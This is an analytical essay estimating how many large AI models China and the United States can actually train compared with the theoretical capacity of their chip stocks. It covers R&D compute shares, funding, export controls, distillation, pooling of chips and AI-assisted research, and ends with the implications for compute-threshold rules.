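| Company | Period | Revenue | Inference compute | R&D compute | Share of R&D compute that sales could cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.5 billion | $2.7 billion | $4.1 billion | 44% |
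| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $53 million | $38 million | $142 million | 11% |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $27 million | $9 million | $183 million | 10% |

These shares would be even lower after paying staff. MiniMax and Z.ai therefore depended on investors to fund at least nine-tenths of their R&D compute. If investors had stopped funding them, both companies would have had to cut their research almost immediately, even if many chips elsewhere in China were idle.

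### Customers, investors and the next model

Chips that serve customers earn money immediately, while chips used for research may earn something in a year or two. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on compute to serve customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.3 billion, nearly $7 for each dollar spent. When customers are waiting and Anthropic can't get more chips quickly, it has a strong incentive to move some from research to serving customers. The last chips moved would earn less than the average, but they could earn much less and still cover their cost.

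Kahn also gives $9.7 billion as the cost of R&D compute in the same six months, but this is probably the total for all purposes, which leaves at most $7.3 billion for R&D after subtracting the $2.4 billion. If R&D alone had cost $9.7 billion, total compute would have cost $12.1 billion. Forlini reports that all of Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, so the first quarter would have cost $6.5 billion, more than the company's revenue at the time.

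Even so, Anthropic still spent most of its compute budget on things other than serving paying customers. A developer that stops doing research soon has an inferior model, and its customers can go elsewhere. Mowshowitz partly attributes Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's. Chinese laboratories are less free to put compute into research, if Lin Junyang of Alibaba was right that serving users already took most of it.

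Investors also have to decide whether a new model is worth its cost, and that cost includes the experiments. Let F be the cost of the final run and s its share of R&D compute spending. If a successful model earns V after the cost of serving its users, and the chance of success is p, then paying for the project makes sense only if

**p × V > F ÷ s**

A final run the size of GPT-4's costs $34 million. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs used 10 to 23 percent of the compute at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax. At those shares, the whole project needs about $150 million to $340 million of compute. If half of such projects succeed, a successful model has to earn $300 million to $680 million to cover the compute, and more to pay the company's staff. MiniMax had $15 million left from nine months of sales after paying for inference, so its investors were clearly counting on future growth.

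Once a company has paid for its experiments, it can't get that money back, so another final run is worthwhile if it would earn more than the run itself costs. This helps explain why developers often release several sizes of a model together. But a second model of similar quality would take most of its customers from the first, and competition is already pushing prices down. Lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan.

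Some investors want more than a direct profit, so they may pay for models that would never earn back their cost. In China, these investors include state funds, which are major backers of AI, and Tencent and Alibaba, which own shares in the start-ups they compete with. But ChinaTalk finds that most of the Chinese industry is much shorter of cash than the American industry, and that Beijing is wary of a bubble.

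### Chips that money cannot buy

The law can prevent a developer from using chips it can afford. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). ChinaTalk attributes about 1 million of China's 2.8 million H100 equivalents to remote access, so the rule could affect more than a third of that total.

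According to unnamed sources in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The prediction is plausible if Moonshot does most of its work abroad. If half of a project's time depends on the number of chips, the developer would have to lose two-thirds of them for the schedule to double. But the rule requires a license rather than banning access completely, and it is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

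MiniMax may also be exposed, since some of its suppliers are in Singapore. Z.ai is probably less directly exposed because its disclosed cloud suppliers are all Chinese. It could still be hurt if companies cut off from foreign chips bid for those inside China, which would raise rents there without adding computing power.

### Public computing programs

Governments can lend chips to developers who couldn't afford them, but most public programs divide their machines among many users. EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing body, offers companies up to 50,000 chip-hours through a fast application route. Larger projects go through a longer review, and a GPT-4-sized run would take more than 300 times the fast-route limit. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of roughly the H100's speed. Such a run would occupy all of them for about four months, and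 every other project would have to stop.

India has concentrated more of its support on a few developers. Its government subsidizes the rent on chips owned by private cloud companies, and in 2025 it promised the start-up Sarvam AI about 4,000 H100s for six months. That is enough computing power for one training run the size of GPT-4's, with almost nothing left for experiments.

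## A worked estimate from theoretical capacity to models trained

The calculation that gave Sarvam one run and hardly any experiments can also be applied to a whole country. China's 2.8 million H100e could supply 24.5 billion chip-hours a year. ChinaTalk estimates that training and research use about 298 million of them, or 1.2 percent. At OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs took between 9.6 and 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending. Applied to China's 298 million chip-hours, those shares give between 29 and 67 million for final runs. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million, so China could complete about 10 to 24 runs of that size in a year, compared with 8,800 in theory. The same chip-hours would cover 2 to 4 runs the size of GPT-4's.

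The true number is probably several times higher, but even then it would be only about 1 percent of the theoretical figure.

### How much each input matters

If final runs take 15 percent of the compute, roughly the middle of the three companies' range, the calculation gives 16 runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | New value | Runs per year |
|---|---|---|
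| Share for final runs | 9.6% to 22.6% | 10 to 24 |
| Hours for training and research | Half to twice 298 million | 8 to 32 |
| Chip-hours per run | 4.18 million (1.5 times DeepSeek's figure) | 11 |
| Number of chips, with training at 1.2% of their hours | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 10 to 27 |

The estimate would range from 3 runs, if the first three inputs all took their worst values, to 48, if they all took their best.

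The number of chips is hard to estimate, but it matters only if training grows with it. ChinaTalk based its estimate of 298 million hours on what developers do rather than on how many chips they have. If China turned out to have another 2 million H100e unused in warehouses, its theoretical capacity would rise by 70 percent, but the estimate of real runs would not change.

### Testing the 298 million hours

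The estimate is partly circular because it derives a number of runs from a total that was itself based on a guess about the number of runs. ChinaTalk reached that total of 298 million hours by assuming how many runs Chinese developers make, allotting each one 1.5 times DeepSeek-V3's reported hours, and adding overhead. The total also includes about 50 million hours for research not tied to a particular product.

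It doesn't even have to return the same number. If "overhead" means a project's total hours divided by the hours in its final run, then

**runs out = runs assumed × 1.5 × overhead × share for final runs**

If ChinaTalk had assumed 30 runs and doubled their hours to cover experiments, its total would be 251 million hours. Dividing 15 percent of that total by DeepSeek's figure for the hours in one run gives 13 or 14 runs, fewer than half of the 30 assumed. Recovering all 30 would require an overhead multiplier of about 4.4 instead of 2. ChinaTalk allots only a sixth of its total to separate research, so its overhead may well be too small.

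Company accounts are a better test. MiniMax and Z.ai together spent $357 million on R&D compute in a year. At $2 per chip-hour, that would have bought about 180 million hours, or 60 percent of ChinaTalk's total for the entire country. At $3, it would have bought 40 percent. Neither company is among the five large companies in ChinaTalk's estimate (ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent).

Two medium-sized companies spent an estimated $59 million on their final training runs alone, enough to buy about 30 million GPU-hours at $2 an hour. That is enough computing to train DeepSeek-V3 about 11 times, so these two companies would account for all of the country's final runs at the low end of the estimate.

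Two Chinese models from 2026 lead to a similar result. Cunningham estimates that pretraining took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meituan's LongCat 2.0 and 2.4 × 10²⁵ for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Together they used ten times as much as DeepSeek-V3. The K3 figure is uncertain because Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it used, so Cunningham assumed it matched LongCat's 35 trillion tokens. Chinese developers also had more chips in 2026 than in 2025. But in any year, two models shouldn't be able to use up even a low-end estimate of national computing capacity.

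The hardware could support a higher total. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100e. Running continuously, that site would supply 298 million chip-hours in five months.

### A higher total

Only a few Chinese developers have published anything about their compute, so a better national total still requires guesswork. Suppose that MiniMax and Z.ai are two of ten medium-sized laboratories, and that the other eight average half as much, 45 million hours each. Suppose also that each of the five large companies uses 180 million hours, as much as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The total is then 1.44 billion hours, and adding state developers and makers of video and self-driving models would bring it to about 1.5 billion.

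The guess for the large companies is plausible. The roughly 20,000 chips that the leaked minutes attribute to DeepSeek would supply 175 million chip-hours in a year, although some of them serve users. At $2 an hour, 1.5 billion chip-hours would cost $3 billion, which is less than OpenAI alone spent on R&D compute in 2024.

| | In theory | With ChinaTalk's total | With the higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
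| Hours for training and research | 24.5 billion | 298 million | 1.5 billion |
| Hours for final runs | 24.5 billion | 29–67 million | 144–339 million |
| Runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's | 8,800 | 10–24 | 52–122 |
| Runs the size of GPT-4's | 1,460 | 2–4 | 9–20 |

Doubling the total again, to 3 billion hours, would give roughly 100 to 240 runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's. That is still under 3 percent of the theoretical number, so the conclusion holds even if its weakest input is off by a large amount.

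The same steps work for American companies, and the starting data are better. If the five largest American developers all divided their compute as OpenAI did, they had about 3 million H100e for R&D at the end of 2025. Those chips supply 26 billion hours a year, more than China's entire stock supplies. If final training runs used 9.6 percent of those hours, as at OpenAI, they would get 2.5 billion hours, enough for 150 runs the size of GPT-4's or six the size of Grok 4's. The theoretical capacity of the United States is 7,500 runs the size of GPT-4's or 310 the size of Grok 4's.

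### Why the losses cannot simply be multiplied

Multiplying together a percentage for each factor that keeps chips from training models is unreliable because the percentages overlap.

Idle time is the worst case of double counting, because the R&D spending that Denain and Wu analyzed already includes the hours when rented chips sit unused between experiments. Suppose a developer rents 1,000 chip-hours and uses 150 for a final run and 550 for experiments, and the other 300 are idle between jobs. Final runs then take 15 percent of its spending. Subtracting the idle 30 percent first and then taking 15 percent of the remainder would give 105 hours for final runs instead of 150.

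The calculation for China contains this mistake because it uses ChinaTalk's total of 298 million hours. ChinaTalk assumes that a pool of 128,000 H100e is used for training only four months a year, and its total leaves out the other eight. If developers pay for the pool all year, they pay for 1.1 billion hours, and the shares from company accounts should apply to that figure. That gives 39 to 91 runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's. At the top of that range, though, final runs would fill 85 percent of the pool's working hours, leaving too little for experiments. Developers probably use the chips for research between big runs rather than leaving them idle for eight months.

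Failed runs also overlap with experiments. The three companies' accounts group everything except final runs together, so subtracting another tenth for failures would count them twice.

The overlap between money and staff is harder to see. Suppose a shortage of money halves the number of models a company can make, and an analyst finds that a shortage of researchers also halves it. Multiplying the two effects leaves a quarter of the models. But if the company has few researchers because it can't afford more, this counts the same shortfall twice, and the company actually makes half as many models as it otherwise would.

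Counting whole projects avoids most of this. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, available for much of a year, could support a project on the scale of Kimi K3, including its experiments and post-training. Cunningham counts each chip as roughly half an H100e, so the project needs 25,000 to 50,000 H100e. China's whole stock could support 56 to 112 of these projects at once, compared with almost 1,300 final runs of K3's size in theory. If training and research get 6 percent of the stock's hours, as in the higher total, the number of projects falls to between three and seven.

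That is close to the number of Chinese laboratories with competitive models. The match supports the estimate only weakly, because the 6 percent is based on guesses and not every laboratory trains at K3's scale every year.

### Where the hours go and what holds developers back

A breakdown of chip-hours might show that experiments took 85 percent of a developer's compute, but it isn't enough to predict what would happen if the developer had more. That requires knowing the binding constraint, meaning the shortage that would have to ease before the developer could train another model.

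In the simplest case, where nothing can replace anything else,

**runs = the smallest of (runs the chips allow, runs the staff can manage, runs the money pays for)**

A hypothetical company with enough chips for six training runs, staff for four and money for two could complete only two. Doubling its chips would not change that. With enough money for five runs, it could complete four, and would then have to hire staff to do the fifth. A breakdown of chip-hours doesn't include staff, so it would not show this second limit.

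The largest part of the gap may also have little effect on how many models are trained. Idle chips make up much of the gap in China, but many are in small or mismatched clusters, so a developer couldn't use them for a large run even if it got them free. Experiments take up most R&D compute, but a company that gave them up would probably train one worse model rather than five good ones.

Real shortages are less clear-cut than in the formula, because developers can partly make up for having fewer researchers by using more chips, or for having fewer chips by training for longer. Shortages also affect one another, so Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI development, calculates investment, hardware, research and the split between training and inference together. It also includes adjustment costs, which make it expensive to expand computing capacity quickly. *GATE* doesn't estimate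 the number of models trained, and it leaves out data, but its basic approach is right, because a country that got more money for AI would also get more chips and staff, though not immediately.

No study in this field has measured which constraint most limits each developer. From what is known of their circumstances, MiniMax seems to depend most on investors' money, DeepSeek on good chips, and many local data centers on customers and engineers, so a single national answer would hide the differences between them.

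### How many models there really are

Counts of real models are a check on all this, but they vary enormously with what the counter includes.

| What is counted | Period | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models of any size with a compute estimate | Up to January 2025 | 485 | 1,748 (all other countries) |
| Notable models | 2025 | 30 | 50 (United States) |
| Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Up to mid-2025 | 4 | 26 (United States), 3 (others) |

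The top row comes from Epoch AI's general database, which includes many small academic models. The counts of notable models come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey. According to The Next Web (2026), China's count doubled from 15 the year before. Notability depends only partly on size. Epoch AI gives the label to models that cost more than a million dollars to develop, but a small, cheap model can also qualify if it improves on the best result in a recognized test, collects more than 1,000 citations, or is important for its wide use or place in history.

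The bottom row is the most useful because 10²⁵ FLOP is about half the compute used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI's list has 33 models at that scale. The four Chinese ones are ByteDance's Doubao-pro, two versions of Z.ai's GLM-4 and Huawei's Pangu Ultra. France has two and Saudi Arabia has one.

Epoch AI estimates that the four Chinese models took 8.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. At 35 percent utilization, that is 67 million chip-hours, the top of the range for a whole year's final runs under ChinaTalk's total. Their developers released them over about 15 months, so the yearly figure is nearer 54 million. That would leave very little for DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's Qwen models and everything else below the threshold. The higher total fits better, even though China had fewer chips in 2024 than at the end of 2025.

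The list is far from exact. Epoch AI found another 22 models that are probably, but not certainly, below the threshold. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers training compute from test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method would have put DeepSeek-V2 at nearly five times its true compute. Epoch AI gives no compute estimate for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, only a judgment that they belong on the list.

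The 33 models may come from fewer than 33 large pretraining runs, because developers often release several models that share one run. DeepSeek, for example, made its reasoning model R1 from V3. Its V4-Flash-0731, from July 2026, has the same design and size as the April preview, and its gains come from more post-training. Epoch AI leaves out variants of Llama 3.1-405B because they share a pretraining run, but it lists GPT-4o, o1 and o3 separately, even though o1 and o3 probably started from GPT-4o or a similar model.

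Secrecy, by contrast, makes the count too low. Llama 4 Behemoth is on the list only because Meta announced it before deciding not to release it. Models that companies abandon without announcing them are not counted. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data for models above 10²³ FLOP, warns that it may miss models kept secret. It also counts a model once for every country whose institutions worked on it, so adding the country totals overstates the number of models.

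Secret models could close the gap only if they vastly outnumbered disclosed ones. If Chinese developers had hidden nine large models for each one they disclosed, they would have trained 40 in total over all years, compared with a theoretical capacity of almost 3,100 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP in a single year.

### Few models, mostly large

Developers put most of the compute for their final training runs into a few large models. In 2023, about 90 percent of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used this pattern to forecast how many models would exceed the compute thresholds in government AI rules. They projected the world's training compute for each year, divided it among models of different sizes in proportions based on past years, and calculated how many models could be trained with each portion.

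That proportion severely limits the number of models. Suppose the largest run uses a fifth of a year's training compute. Any model within a factor of ten of that uses at least a fiftieth, so 90 percent of the compute can train at most 45 of them, and far fewer if several are nearly as large as the largest. The other 10 percent could train hundreds of small models.

For China, the higher total gives final runs about 225 million hours if their share is 15 percent. A run the size of Kimi K3's takes 19 million hours. If 90 percent of the hours go to models between a tenth of K3's size and its full size, and the typical one takes 6 million hours, there would be about 33 of them, plus several dozen smaller ones. The earlier figure of 80 runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's is a measure of compute, not an estimate of how many such models exist.

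The concentration is even stronger in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which covers only notable models. In the median year since 2010, only three models worldwide used more than a tenth as much compute as the largest, although that number rose quickly after 2019.

Countries also differ in how fast their largest models grow, which a count of models doesn't show. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train China's ten largest models grew 2.9-fold a year between late 2021 and January 2025, while for the ten largest elsewhere it grew 4.8-fold a year. At those rates, the gap would widen by a factor of about 4.5 over three years.

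Both forecasts date from spring 2025, so there has been time to see how they are doing.

| Threshold | Date | Kumar and Manning | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | End of 2025 | 45 | – |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | End of 2026 | 77 | – |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | End of 2025 | 7 | about 10 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | End of 2026 | 24 | about 30 |

These are central estimates for all models worldwide up to each date. Epoch AI's other scenarios for 10²⁶ FLOP range from about 10 to 80 models at the start of 2027. The two forecasts differ slightly in what they count, because Epoch AI includes only notable models and treats DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one.

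For the lower threshold, Kumar and Manning look about right so far. Epoch AI had found 33 models by mid-2025, or up to 55 if all the doubtful ones qualify. No equally careful count has followed. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months, which would be consistent with a total of 77.

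The forecasts for 10²⁶ FLOP look too high. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has only two models above that threshold, Grok-3 and, more doubtfully, Claude Opus 4, and Grok 4 makes a third. Since then, GPT-5 has probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which was also below the threshold. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 have stayed below it too, and K3 used about a quarter of the threshold amount. Developers may have models above the threshold that they haven't described or released, so the forecasts could still be right without outsiders being able to tell.

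## How far the gap can be narrowed, and what it means for policy

Developers could get more out of the same chips by copying what rivals have learned, combining their chips for one project, or having AI systems do some of the research. But even a large cut in the computing used for experiments would leave a country far below its theoretical capacity. By the higher estimate, China's developers use about 1.5 billion chip-hours a year for training and research. If they stopped experimenting and put all of those hours into final runs, they would complete about 89 runs the size of GPT-4's, or 6 percent of the theoretical 1,460.

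### Copying what others have learned

A developer that knows how a rival solved a problem can skip many of the tests that led to the solution. It can learn this from published papers or gossip, or by hiring the people who did the work. Sometimes it only needs to know that something is possible. Epoch AI points out that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for o1.

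A company's training data may be more valuable to copy than its published model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training recipes and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on each combination. Over that period, better data reduced the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, while better models and training methods reduced it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used only about a two-millionth of GPT-4's compute, so the proportions could be quite different at full size. But if data matters nearly as much there, a company that copies a rival's design without its data will miss most of the benefit.

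Some designs also bring large gains only in large runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a method that saves 10 percent of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. A company with few chips would gain little from copying such a method.

Developers can get around some of the secrecy about data by training on a rival's outputs. In this form of distillation, they send a stronger model many questions and train their own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of doing this with more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI thinks these could have supplied 100 billion tokens. By comparison, developers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion.

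The amount of compute that distillation saves depends on what the new model must be good at. Epoch AI compares R1 with smaller models trained on its outputs, using a test of competition mathematics (MATH) and a test of graduate-level science (GPQA).

| Model | Parameters used per token | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
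| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model kept nearly all of R1's score in mathematics but lost almost a third of its score in science. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can cut compute several-fold across a broad range of abilities, though probably less than tenfold. The copier still needs to do its own reinforcement learning to reason well in many settings, and the rival can keep its best models from the public.

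Denain and Wu looked for signs of copying in company accounts. If copying replaces experiments, companies behind the frontier should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, which fits this prediction, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's and doesn't clearly fit. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

The test could miss copying even if companies' accounts were perfect. A company that trains on a rival's outputs may need a smaller final run as well as fewer experiments. If it halves both, the share spent on final runs stays the same even though the whole project costs half as much. So Z.ai's low share isn't much evidence that it copies less. Its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, though it could have learned that from AI-generated text on the web.

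Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, which many Chinese developers face. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The richest laboratories also learn from their rivals by reading their papers and hiring their staff. A company that fully understood a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own. Training compute has recently grown about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, and at those rates the leaders' effective compute doubles in three months.

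These are good reasons to think that copying won't get a company with few chips to the frontier. They matter less for the number of models a country can train. A developer content to match last year's best model needs only about a third of the compute used to train that model, and can copy much of the training recipe.

### Pooling chips for one project

A government or a large company can also move chips from many uses to one priority project. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares chips to production lines. A manufacturer with few lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many products or sell them in large numbers. RAND argues that total compute limits how many leading AI companies a country can support, how many models they can train at once and how widely they can offer them, but that it is much less of an obstacle to training one good model.

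This mostly holds for China. A run the size of Grok 4's, the largest on record, would take about 400 million H100-hours. To finish in three months, a developer would need about 183,000 H100e, or 6.5 percent of China's stock. Huawei's data center at Horinger, with an estimated 81,000 H100e, could complete the run alone in just under seven months if its chips reached 35 percent utilization.

The experiments are a bigger problem than the final run. If the final run took 15 percent of the project's compute, the whole project would need about 2.7 billion chip-hours. That is 11 percent of what China's chips could supply in a year, but almost twice the higher estimate of what all Chinese developers now use for training and research. China could probably manage one such project, but many of its other developers would have to wait or find idle chips.

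Pooling would save some compute by ending duplicated work. Suppose five developers each use 100 million chip-hours, 85 million of them on experiments, and 40 percent of those experiments repeat work another of the five has already done. Merging the developers would free 170 million chip-hours, more than twice what they use for final runs. The 40 percent is only illustrative, because nobody has measured the real figure. But a merged project would lose the benefit of five independent attempts. If its training recipe turned out badly, as Meta's did with Llama 4 Behemoth, no other team would have a different one.

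The practical obstacles start with the chips. RAND estimated in 2025 that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, which would use more energy and make the work harder to divide. Nvidia's networking and software were also well ahead of the Chinese alternatives. Buying or seizing more of the country's chips wouldn't solve this, because a job runs much less efficiently on a mix of brands. More than a third of China's 2.8 million H100e is abroad, where the new American license rule may put it out of reach. Many of the best chips at home are already used to serve users, so a state project would have to take them from companies that earn money with them.

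*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes how a country that adds chips can run short of electricity, cooling water, data or skilled staff, each with its own delay. The paper's model has no numbers, so it can't show which shortage would come first. A large company probably has an easier time than a government, since it already controls its chips and employs people who know how to use them.

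### Having AI systems do the research

AI systems already write much of the code for experiments, and they are improving quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

It is harder to tell how much faster this makes research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa (2026) argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' output there. The gain is smaller than eightfold partly because research involves more than writing code. Chan and colleagues list choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and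 analyzing the results. AI helps with all of these tasks, but the group found little data on how well it monitors and repairs large training runs.

The most striking evidence of faster progress is the roughly sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining record, which Cotra and Denain date to February 2026.

AI agents may have contributed to this, but the record doesn't show how much. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2's pretraining was hardly better than that of GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. After such a long flat stretch, even an ordinary recovery would look dramatic. gw thinks delayed human research and spare chips explain most of the recovery. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly due to how the loss was measured, which is possible because OpenAI used a small set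 of its own code.

Measures of what the finished models can do show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

Anthropic's models started to improve about twice as fast in late 2025, and many people credit coding agents. A 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page on LessWrong, suggests that Anthropic may instead have got a benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and agents were still too weak to be the cause. The case that agents speed up coding is therefore much stronger than the case that they caused either speedup in model improvement.

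Faster research leads to more final runs only if the chips previously sat idle while people worked. In that case, if people's work takes up half of a project's time and agents halve that part, the developer can finish a third more models in the same time. If the chips were already busy with other projects, the agents' experiments join the queue. DeepSeek, which seems to have more ideas than chips, would probably see mostly longer queues. A half-idle data center that lacks good engineers might gain more, provided its chips are suitable.

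The supply of research labor from agents can also grow faster than the supply of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that additional research labor has already about doubled the pace of progress without being held back by a shortage of compute. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, but that bottlenecks could still appear later. With equal weights on chips and labor and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, no amount of extra labor could more than double the pace of research if the number of chips stayed the same. A doubling from labor alone would therefore point to a higher elasticity. But the number of chips has been growing quickly, so it is hard to know how much of the speed-up came from labor.

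To double its research with the same chips, a developer would need more than five times as much research labor if the elasticity is 0.7, and a little over three times as much if it is 2. Agents also use chips, and they accounted for about 12 percent of Anthropic's R&D compute in the week the company measured.

The best hope for more final runs is that AI will choose experiments better. In *TasteVal*, the best AI model led the best human attempts by a factor of 2.3. If a developer that uses 85 percent of its compute for experiments could cut that compute by the same factor, it could train almost twice as many models of the same quality. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that a burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI helping to find them. Those advances would also lower the compute needed per model. So far, though, developers have used such gains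 mainly to build better models, and they will probably keep running more experiments as long as the experiments are useful.

### What idle chips imply for export controls

China trains very few models for the number of chips it has, and people draw opposite conclusions from this about export controls. Some conclude that the controls matter little. If most of China's chips are idle or doing other work, then denying it more should barely reduce the number of models it trains, and it would do better to use the chips it already has.

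This requires that developers short of chips can use the idle ones, and that any additional imports would also end up idle. Neither seems likely for good Nvidia chips. Many of China's idle chips are unsuitable for large training runs, while leading laboratories say they can't get enough good ones. A shipment could also make more difference to a single laboratory than an average suggests. Another 100,000 H100e would add less than 4 percent to China's stock, but it would be five times what DeepSeek reportedly had in mid-2026.

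The argument is more convincing for chips like those China already has in excess. Sending more weak chips to a half-empty municipal data center would help the country's AI research very little.

Export controls do the most damage to experiments and to serving users, which take far more chips than final training runs. A country can keep producing a few excellent models while its companies test fewer ideas and turn away customers. IFP opposes selling H200 chips to China on these grounds. It estimates that without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted H200 sales could reduce that to between about 1.2 and 6.7 times as much. IFP expects imported chips to add to China's supply rather than replace Chinese ones, because Huawei and others can't meet demand.

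For this to be right, the controls have to reduce the number of chips Chinese developers can use. Many chips get around them, with smuggling and remote access accounting for more than half of the 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's count. IFP's ratios also describe one year's production, and the gap in existing chips was much smaller at the end of 2025, about 14.4 million H100e to 2.8 million. Extra chips must also lead to useful research. As a rough estimate, the spending of MiniMax and Z.ai suggests that 10 percent more R&D compute would increase their research by about 7 percent, which is a substantial return. Finally, copying must not make up for most of the loss, and Epoch AI's analysis suggests it makes up for only part.

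The second conclusion fits the evidence better, because the controls keep out the chips that China's best laboratories lack. The effect of the controls should appear in how long projects take, how many companies stay near the frontier, and whether Chinese developers have to limit their users, rather than in a count of large models. RAND similarly argues that the American advantage lies in being able to use AI across the whole economy.

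Automated research could make the controls matter more. When AI agents do research, chips used for inference do some of the researchers' work, in addition to running experiments. A country with many more chips could then run many more AI researchers, and policymakers would learn less about who is ahead from the usual distinction between serving users and developing models.

### Why thresholds based on the final run miss most R&D compute

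Some AI rules single out models by their training compute. A threshold that counts only the final run leaves out most of the compute the developer used. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer's final run used just under that and took 15 percent of its R&D compute spending. If the experiments used chips as efficiently as the final run, the whole project took about 6.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If they were half as efficient, which is more realistic, it took about 3.8 × 10²⁶.

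Copying makes the final training run an even poorer guide. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of a rival model's answers takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of 10²⁵. The copy may be nearly as good at some tasks as a model that took far more compute to develop, and its FLOP total excludes the compute used to develop the rival model.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the rule. If regulators want to know which released models might be dangerous, the final run is a reasonable first filter, because a failed experiment doesn't make the released model any more capable. If they want to know how much research a company or country can do, or how fast it might build the next model, they need the total compute used for R&D. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments have companies report confidentially how they divide their compute, perhaps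 publishing only totals for the industry. These reports would also provide the figures that outsiders now piece together from stock market filings.

Another option is to measure the model instead of the compute. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Better algorithms would then count toward the limit, unlike under a compute threshold. Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures. But Lorica explains that because loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning, a limit on pretraining could encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, or to spend the wait finding better ways to train. Loss is also hard to compare between companies that divide text into tokens differently and train on different data.

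### Theoretical capacity as a ceiling

Theoretical capacity is useful in these debates only as an upper limit, which can show that a project is impossible. For example, China's chips at the end of 2025 could have supplied only about 60 percent of the compute needed to complete a run 100 times the size of Grok 4's in a year, even at 35 percent utilization and running nothing else. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach that size in about three years. A country whose stock of chips stopped growing would therefore eventually be unable to keep up, however well it used them.

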